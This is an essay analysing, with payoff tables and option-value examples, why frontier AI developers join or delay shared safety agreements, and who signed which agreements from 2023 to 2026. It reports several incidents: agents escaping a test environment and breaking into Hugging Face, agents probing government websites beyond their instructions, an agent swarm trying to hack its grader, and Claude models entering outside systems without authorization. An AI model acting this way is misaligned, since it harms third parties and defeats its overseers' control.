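# When AI developers join shared safety commitments, and why they wait

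## What developers are asked to join and what joining costs them

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models, and since 2023 governments, researchers and some of the companies' own staff have urged them to make safety promises together. The promises range from publishing a document to halting a training run. Most of the burden falls on a company as soon as it starts to keep its promise. The benefit is less certain, because it depends on dangers that nobody has yet seen in full and on whether rivals make the same promise. A company asked to join can sign now, later or never. It has some reason to expect to know more about the danger in a year, which makes signing later more attractive.

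A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *shared commitment* is a safety promise, either voluntary or legally binding, that several developers or several states make together. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary one, in which six AI companies agreed with the US president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Participation* means joining a commitment and *compliance* means keeping it. A company may sign a commitment and not fully keep it, or do everything the signatories promised without signing.

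A *unilateral step* is a restraint that one developer adopts whatever the others do. OpenAI took one in August 2026, when it paused part of its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole industry had to coordinate on shared safety standards, but the company went ahead alone, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), likewise committed his company to act alone, by accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. He left limits on the speed of AI progress to coordination among companies and then among states. The restraints that Anthropic would adopt only with others are, roughly, the ones that would place a large burden on it.

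### Four obligations, from cheap to expensive

Proposals often bundle obligations that burden developers to very different degrees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) puts risk assessments and audits in the same legislative outline as speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. A company might accept some of these obligations right away and resist others for years, so it helps to consider them separately.

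Publishing a safety policy is the least demanding commitment. The policy states which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic counted more than 16 frontier companies that had committed to follow such plans ahead of the Paris AI summit of 2025. Fuller disclosure is somewhat more demanding. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, as The Decoder describes it, developers would also release a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. This disclosure takes staff time and may embarrass the company, but it doesn't delay a model unless the company's own policy includes a condition that does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling developer would find hard to game.

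Admitting outside testers puts trade secrets at risk. In an early 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Agreeing on continuing access has been harder. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The information a company most wants to protect can also be what an assessor needs to judge a model's risks. Anthropic eventually gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access close to that of its own risk teams. It kept model architecture and customer data off limits, and it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.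 Mowshowitz thinks this falls short of the employee-like access Anthropic had promised, and attributes the shortfall to intellectual property.

A developer that delays a release loses revenue at once and may lose a *first-mover advantage*, the lasting gain from reaching the market before rivals. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) trace that advantage to customers who find switching troublesome and to scarce talent, data and hardware that the leader can secure early. They also concede that it may not exist, since a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Recent delays came from government pressure more than from any agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone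 the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These episodes illustrate what a delay involves but are weak evidence of which delays a developer would agree to.

Slowing or pausing training is the most burdensome obligation, because it can delay every later model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That figure excludes the delay, which is probably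 the larger loss; OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, OpenAI again halted training of its latest models after its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

*Pacing* is also one of the more demanding commitments. It means slowing the growth of AI capability enough for safety work to keep up, without halting it. Amodei favors pacing and calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.

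### Why the rival's choice matters

The disadvantages described so far would apply even to a developer with no competitors. Competition adds another, which depends on what other developers do. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
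| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining too and 4 by racing. If A races, it is *free-riding*, because it benefits from the safety that B's restraint provides and also takes B's customers. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had restrained.

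Game theorists call this the *prisoner's dilemma*. Signing a commitment does not solve it alone, because two developers that have signed face the same four outcomes when they decide whether to comply, and each still does better by breaking the commitment.

The game changes if the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. This might happen because customers and courts punish the company that cut corners, or because its own model is likely to do it serious damage. If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing, so A restrains. If B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining, so A races too. Each developer wants to do what the other does, so the game has two stable outcomes, one where both restrain and one where both race. This is the *assurance game*, or stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together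 but can each catch a hare alone.

In the assurance game, A's decision depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. If A puts that probability at *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. In the original table, restraint is still worth 3*p*, but racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more at every value of *p*, so A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain.

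Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, set out the general form of this comparison in 2019. Their paper is now a piece of history. It predates all the agreements of 2023 to 2026, and its worked cases include facial recognition and self-driving cars. But later arguments about cooperation between developers still use much the same parts. Write *a* for the payoff when both restrain, *b* for restraining alone, *c* for racing alone and *d* for when both race. A developer restrains if

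*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The paper's five factors are the five ways to shift this inequality toward restraint. High trust raises *p*, and shared upside raises *a*. Low exposure raises *b*, so a company loses less when its rival doesn't match its restraint. Low advantage reduces *c*, the reward for exploiting a rival's restraint, and shared downside reduces *d*.

*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary for general readers, illustrates some of these with examples from other industries. Electronics makers had to adopt lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so they had little to fear from a rival that refused (low exposure). After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US nuclear operators created and funded a body to inspect their own plants, because one operator's failure could damage public trust in all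 of them (shared downside).

Trust works differently from the other four factors. Meetings, published safety budgets and friendly statements can raise *p*, but a higher *p* helps only if *a* is already larger than *c*, meaning that a developer would rather restrain alongside its rival than exploit the rival's restraint. If *c* is larger, and a developer that restrains alone also does worse than one that races along with the rest, the payoffs have to change first. Askell and colleagues reasonably treat trust and incentives as reinforcing each other, but the order in which they change matters when designing a commitment.

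The paper also acknowledges its simplifications. In practice, restraint comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and rivals can't always tell whether an agreement is being kept. The paper assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage and describes its result as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

### Which game developers are in

People in the industry mostly describe the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the name and reports a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing development, on the ground that no company can realistically slow down alone. That complaint fits both versions of the table, because a developer that restrains alone gets 0 in each. The versions differ only in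 what a developer would do if it were sure that the others would hold back. Public statements are weak evidence about that, because a developer can say "we would slow down if everyone did" without giving anything up.

Researchers also disagree about the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents and rejects a payoff table in which racing is always the best reply, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states rather than companies, cites earlier work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young for the view that the race is a trust dilemma, closer to the assurance game. These are all arguments about what the payoffs must be, not measurements of what a developer would gain or lose.

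Developers' incentives to join may also depend on what the commitment requires. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This classification is part of the test design rather than a finding, but it fits the difference in costs. A developer could gain a great deal if it keeps training models while all the others pause, but it gains little from being the only one without a published safety policy.

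OpenAI's pauses don't fit the table well, in which lone restraint is the worst outcome. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* called the August slowdown unusual for a company that had sped up its vetting as competition grew. One plausible explanation is that continuing had become risky too, because its agents had just attacked another company and a second incident could have been worse. Two weeks is also a short pause. What a developer gains or loses from restraint depends on its recent accidents and on how long the restraint lasts, and the two-row table includes neither.

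### What the table leaves out

The table's largest omission is time, since both developers choose once, simultaneously, and already know the payoffs. Real developers face the same choice repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that this repetition can help, because the threat of retaliation makes exploiting a rival less profitable and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt. They add that very rapid progress would undo this by making the choice closer to a single round.

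Danger can also build up during a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development pays better in every round, and two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can each expect a total of 59. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk does not ruin them. Safety is therefore the better joint policy once the risk of ruin passes about 13 percent, even though it pays less in every round.

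*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also lets the firms' positions change over time. Two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety work can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing can hold without any government, but permanent racing by both firms cannot. At intermediate risk, either is possible, much as in the assurance game.

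The later firms stop in this model, the longer the danger lasts, because it persists until safety catches up. If safety advances at a quarter of the firms' top speed, one year of racing from a safe position takes three years of standing still to undo. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know from the outset how risk depends on the gap between safety and the technology. A developer deciding in 2026 whether to join a shared commitment doesn't know this, and the gap may widen while it waits to learn more.

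## Who joined which agreement, and when, from 2023 to 2026

Despite this uncertainty, several leading American companies signed each of five agreements between July 2023 and September 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all five. The terms differ so much that signatures mean little on their own. Some of these agreements take almost no effort to keep, and some signatories have not kept the more demanding ones.

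### Promises with no law behind them, 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. COSSA's *White House Secures Commitments from Leading AI Companies for Safer AI Development* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to test new models before release, partly with outsiders, to guard the models' weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and to report publicly what their models can and can't do. Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the promises, and most had no deadline.

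The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were easier to check. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and sixteen companies signed at first. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu among them. Nvidia, the American startup Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

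The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) highlights the signatories' commitment not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. As written, this is the most demanding obligation in any of the five agreements, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, so it can sign without knowing whether the clause will ever restrict it.

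Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not completed even the first step, publishing a framework, by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues counted twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025, which matches the number of remaining signatories. A count made today would be harder to interpret, because a company that publishes now may be keeping its promise or simply obeying the law. California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow such a framework since January 1, 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect a year later.

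Companies can also change their policies after publishing them. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that pausing alone makes little sense while rivals continue.

Chinese developers have mostly made their safety commitments within China. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 added a pledge to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed it. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which found that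 only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

### The European Code and the New Delhi commitments

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the EU's AI Act places legal obligations on every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Following the Code is one way to show compliance, and a company that refuses to sign must still satisfy the Act another way. We can therefore infer less from a refusal here than from one in Seoul, since a company may object to the Code's version of the rules and still do much of what they require.

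The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. They must have a safety framework before they put a model on the market. They must also define tiers of risk, including at least one beyond what current models can do, and report serious incidents quickly. Zhang and colleagues give the reporting deadline as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

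Independent experts finished the EU code of practice on July 10, 2025. On August 1, the day before the AI Act's obligations began, Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission had offered signatories simpler compliance and said it would focus enforcement on whether they followed the Code. They could also expect smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta declined to sign, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join.

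The list has since become slightly shorter. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter and must meet its transparency and copyright duties in some other way. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still absent. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but mergers or closures could also explain why the list shrank.

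The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Its powers to investigate and punish began on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

At the New Delhi summit on February 19, 2026, companies agreed to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems and to improve the evaluation of models in many languages. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the usage data as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity.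 Neither commitment restricts developing or releasing a dangerous model, so we can learn almost nothing from the signatures about whether a company would accept such a restriction.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the White House Accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Amodei later described a swarm of agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but OpenAI called the incident unprecedented (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

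The US government first responded in early August, when it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to discuss rules for frontier models. It kept the resulting rulebook private. Smaller labs were unhappy about this, according to the headline of Nolan's report, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). In September a coalition asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needed it to write its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A developer can hardly judge whether to join an arrangement if it hasn't seen the terms, and outsiders can't tell who is complying.

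Employees of the leading companies had already called for control over the pace of development, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity. On September 12, Amodei published his essay in favor of pacing. Berkowitz (2026) gives the sequence in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

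The companies had endorsed a principle but had not signed an agreement, and Berkowitz observed that they still had to agree on what "slow" and outside oversight would mean. Altman then said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to admit embedded evaluators. President Trump, who had dismissed fears of catastrophe as a "hoax", pushed back against a slowdown. Chinese state media also rejected the idea, and Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind in China.

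Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's preferred term for AI. According to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and grew out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch on September 29, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support.

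The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats receive particular attention, and the controls should keep models from hacking other systems.
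- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might be the most important part if it protects them from antitrust suits.

The Accord has no legal force and no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Its four layers include no limit on the speed of development, although Amodei's essay proposed one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* argues that the four layers don't go much further than the signatories' existing commitments, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators.

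Amazon and Microsoft are the most notable American companies that did not sign. Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir attended the lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese or European developer has signed either.

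The original text had no timetable, but the signatories accepted one when they met administration officials on December 3, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. None of these dates has arrived, so compliance can't be measured yet.

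The table shows which agreements the companies most relevant to the argument had joined as of early December 2026. The European column is based on the Commission's September list.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
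| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Not named | Yes |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Joined later | No | Not named | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | Not named | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Not named | No |

### Did visible danger bring developers in?

The order of events in 2026 suggests that developers join once they can see the danger. An incident in July preceded the endorsements of pacing and the Accord in September. Amodei names two developments that convinced him, the incident and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors.

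He also gives a reason that has little to do with alarm. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He believes researchers can learn a lot from current models, so a year of delay would improve safety more now than it would have then. If he is right, the benefit of restraint rose along with the danger, and a developer could have changed its mind for either reason.

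The earlier agreements fit the claim less well. Four of the five came before the July incident, including Seoul, where companies promised not to build a model whose risks they couldn't contain. Developers therefore don't need an accident before they will sign. The one agreement that came afterwards is fairly light. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's embedded evaluators were unilateral steps. The incident seems to have changed companies' statements and individual actions more than their joint commitments.

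Light obligations explain a good deal of this. Twenty companies signed the Seoul agreement, but only twelve had produced a document by the end of 2025. Meta signed the other four agreements but not the European Code, the only one tied to a law with fines. Meta's chief executive then drafted an accord with no penalties. But light obligations can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft and Amazon accepted the European Code and stayed out of the much lighter Accord.

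Pending regulation is the explanation that best fits the European case. Companies signed in the three weeks before the Act's obligations began, when no comparably famous accident had occurred, and received easier treatment in return. Pressure from lawmakers was also strong in September 2026, with congressional elections five weeks away. Berkowitz mentions legislators who begged Johnson to keep the House in session and Senator Bernie Sanders's campaign to make the most advanced AI illegal. He suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, also describes the Accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules, and cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who favored stricter guardrails.

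This explanation is hard to separate from visible danger, because the incidents helped alarm voters and legislators. Danger may lead developers to join mainly by making regulation more likely. If so, a warning that only the developers can see, such as a troubling result in a private test, would have much less effect than a break-in that makes the news.

Stock-market listings are another possible motive. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for what could be record public offerings. A company about to sell shares might want to look careful, and might prefer predictable rules to the threat of a ban. But investors also value growth, which pacing would reduce. The simple version of this theory fits OpenAI poorly, since Altman said that the company would not go public in 2026 and could do its safety work better as a private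 company. The theory also doesn't explain the behavior of Google, Meta and Nvidia, which were already public.

A company that is ahead may also favor a slowdown because it would keep its lead if everyone slowed by the same amount. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would preserve both commercial advantage and the American lead over China. He adds that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down, since a longer delay would let Chinese projects that hadn't slowed pull ahead. This helps explain why the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed pacing and why Chinese developers, who would be asked to stay in second place, might not. This motive explains the Accord poorly, because nothing in the Accord stops rivals from overtaking the leaders.

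### The charge of self-interest

Critics have cited much the same facts to argue that the safety campaign is self-serving. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote on September 12, their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season operation. *Regulatory capture* means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Critics worry that large developers could easily afford audits and evaluators that small rivals could not, and that a general slowdown would leave the largest companies in place. August's private rulebook gave this worry some support, because the leading companies took part in the discussion and many smaller ones did not.

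The developers reply partly by citing their record. Amodei says that Anthropic has advocated regulation for years, has been accused of hype and regulatory capture for it, and has tried to put caution before speed. He also committed the company to embedded evaluators before any rival did so or any law required it. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. Critics could point to the weakness of the text Zuckerberg had drafted, but he told reporters that the Accord was "a start" that the whole industry could accept.

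Sacks's challenge is a fair but harsh test of sincerity. As the payoff tables showed, a company may honestly want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing alone, so its failure to go first is weak evidence of bad faith. Going first is better evidence of good faith, and the two companies have done so only in part. They gave something up by accepting outside access and, in OpenAI's case, some delay, but neither has adopted a lasting limit on its own speed.

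An audit that a company requested for selfish reasons can still find a dangerous fault. The charge of self-interest matters more for predicting which terms survive negotiation, since a self-interested group would favor obligations that burden newcomers and drop those that burden itself. The Accord partly fits that pattern because it omits any speed limit. But it doesn't bind newcomers to anything, so it is a poor way to keep competitors out.

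### How far five agreements can go

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed every agreement, so the only contrast between joining and refusing comes from a few companies such as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. This makes the useful sample even smaller than it looks, and each refusal may have had a cause specific to that case. The agreements also differ in subject, sponsor and the burden they place on signatories, so it is risky to attribute a difference in membership to any one feature.

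The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the July incident led to the September endorsements. The incident came within weeks of the start of European fines, in an election year, while AI development was speeding up and two of the main companies were preparing to sell shares. Any of these could have led to the endorsements, and no similar group of developers went through the same months without the incident.

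A list of signed agreements leaves out the proposals that failed. In March 2023 an open letter called on all laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and no leading developer did. Developers' tendency to join agreements that require little of them would probably look stronger if the record included every rejected proposal as well as these five agreements.

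A few cases can rule out sweeping claims. Developers sometimes join before an accident, as they did in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and some don't join after one, as with Microsoft and Amazon in September 2026. We can't estimate from these cases how much an accident raises the chance that a given developer will sign. The most useful comparison would be between a period with a binding law in prospect and no dramatic accident, and one with an accident and no law in prospect. Europe in the summer of 2025 was close to the first, and most of the leading Western developers signed. The second has not occurred, so the record supports regulation as a reason for signing somewhat better than it supports visible danger.

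## Why a developer may gain by waiting

A developer that stays out of an agreement when it opens may still join later. Apple, for instance, signed the White House commitments a year after they opened. Even a company that takes the danger seriously may do better by waiting. It may find out whether the danger is real before it gives anything up, benefit from other companies' restraint in the meantime, see what happens to a rival that releases a risky model first, or protect its own lead. These motives look the same from outside, but what would persuade a company to join depends on which one it has.

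### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studied the value of waiting in decisions about wild land before they applied the idea widely to companies. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land whose future worth as wilderness is unknown. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build on it if it turns out to be worth little as wilderness, but an owner who builds can't restore it if it turns out to have been precious. Leaving the land alone therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*. A comparison of today's expected costs and benefits leaves this value out.

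Dixit and Pindyck (1994) brought similar reasoning to business investment. A company that builds a factory suited to only one product can't get its money back if demand disappoints. It also gives up the option to wait for better, though never complete, information. The factory has to earn enough to cover the value of that lost option as well as the cost of construction. In a model of a single firm, Pindyck found that under moderate uncertainty the firm should build much less capacity than it would if it could reverse the investment.

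The *option value of waiting* is what someone gains by putting off a costly decision until more is known. The OECD explains, in a discussion of cost-benefit analysis, that waiting has this value only when there is uncertainty, the decision is hard to undo, and delay offers a chance to learn more. The more expensive safety commitments meet all three conditions. A developer can't recover the months lost by delaying a model, or take back a trade secret it has shown to an outside assessor. Publishing a safety policy is easier to undo, because the company can rewrite it later. A right to leave an agreement would also make joining easier to reverse, which would reduce the gain from waiting.

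The same reasoning can favor restraint. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the irreversible act was building on the land, and the nearest equivalent here is developing a dangerous AI system. A developer considering its own finances may see joining as the irreversible step, while people who would suffer from a catastrophe may see unrestrained development that way. So whether option value favors joining early or late depends on whose losses count and which are permanent.

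### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented, and the gains and losses are one developer's, not society's. The danger is real with probability *p* = 0.3. If it is real, the agreement saves the developer *B* = 10, perhaps by preventing an accident that would wreck its business. The developer loses *c* = 2 by joining, whether or not the danger is real. The other developers join too.

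Joining now is worth *pB* − *c*, which is 3 − 2 = 1.0.

A developer that waits will join only if a sign of danger appears. If the danger isn't real, it loses nothing. If the danger is real, it gains *B* − *c* = 8, but only if the sign comes in time and the developers then reach an agreement that works. The probability that both happen is *s*, the *late-agreement chance*. Waiting is therefore worth *ps*(*B* − *c*), or 2.4*s*.

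| Late-agreement chance | Joining now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.16 | Wait |
| *s* = 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.96 | Join now |

The two choices are equally good when *ps*(*B* − *c*) = *pB* − *c*. Dividing both sides by *p*(*B* − *c*) gives the break-even point:

*s* = (*pB* − *c*) / (*p*(*B* − *c*)) = 1.0 / 2.4, or about 0.42.

Above that point the developer should wait. We can see why by subtracting the value of joining now from the value of waiting, which leaves (1 − *p*)*c* − *p*(1 − *s*)(*B* − *c*). The first term is the cost the developer saves if the danger turns out not to be real, which averages 1.4. The second is the benefit it loses if the danger is real and the late agreement fails.

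For a late agreement to succeed, the danger sign has to come in time, the developers have to agree, and their agreement has to work. Even if each step has a three-in-four chance once the previous one has happened, the combined chance is only 0.42, almost exactly the break-even point. Nobody has measured *s* for AI, and a danger sign may fail to bring rivals together even when everyone sees it.

The break-even point also depends on the cost of joining. If joining costs 0.5 instead of 2, the developer should wait only when *s* is above 0.88. If it costs 2.5, waiting is better whenever *s* is above 0.22. This loosely fits the record, since developers signed several undemanding agreements before any famous accident but have still not agreed on a speed limit. A higher probability of danger also favors joining early. At *p* = 0.5 and a cost of 2, the break-even point rises to 0.75.

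The public may want the developer to join when the developer would rather wait. If the agreement would save society as a whole 50 and still cost 2, the break-even point for society is 0.90. At any *s* between 0.42 and 0.90, the developer does best by waiting, although society would do best if it joined now. This can happen even when the developer judges the danger correctly, because it may bear only a small part of the harm.

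Economists have two measures of option value, one from the study of wild land and a later one from Dixit and Pindyck, and it is easy to use the wrong one here. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two are related. According to *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014), the older measure is the value of learning to someone who has already waited, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting. At *s* = 0.4, news about the danger is worth 0.96 to a developer that has already waited, since without news it would do best never to join. Waiting is still the worse choice by 0.04, so expecting to know more next year is not a good enough reason to delay.

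### When everyone waits

Developers partly determine *s*, which the example treats as fixed. If nobody joins early, nobody drafts the standards, trains the auditors or learns which terms work. Meanwhile the models improve, and a company that has pulled ahead has more to lose by slowing down.

Suppose there are two developers, and the agreement protects nobody until both have joined. The chance of a late agreement is 0.9 if at least one of them joins early and does the preparatory work, and 0.4 if neither does. If both join now, each gets 1.0. If only one joins now, it gets 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 0.7 and the other gets 2.16. If both wait, each gets 0.96. Each does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait and end up slightly worse off than if both had joined. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, although the danger hasn't appeared yet and both developers would join if it did.

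If the chance of agreement after both have waited is only 0.2, waiting together is worth 0.48 to each developer. A developer that expects its rival to wait does better by joining alone, which is worth 0.7. But each would rather have the other join first, because the one that waits then gets 2.16. A low chance of late agreement can therefore give one developer a reason to join without giving both a reason to.

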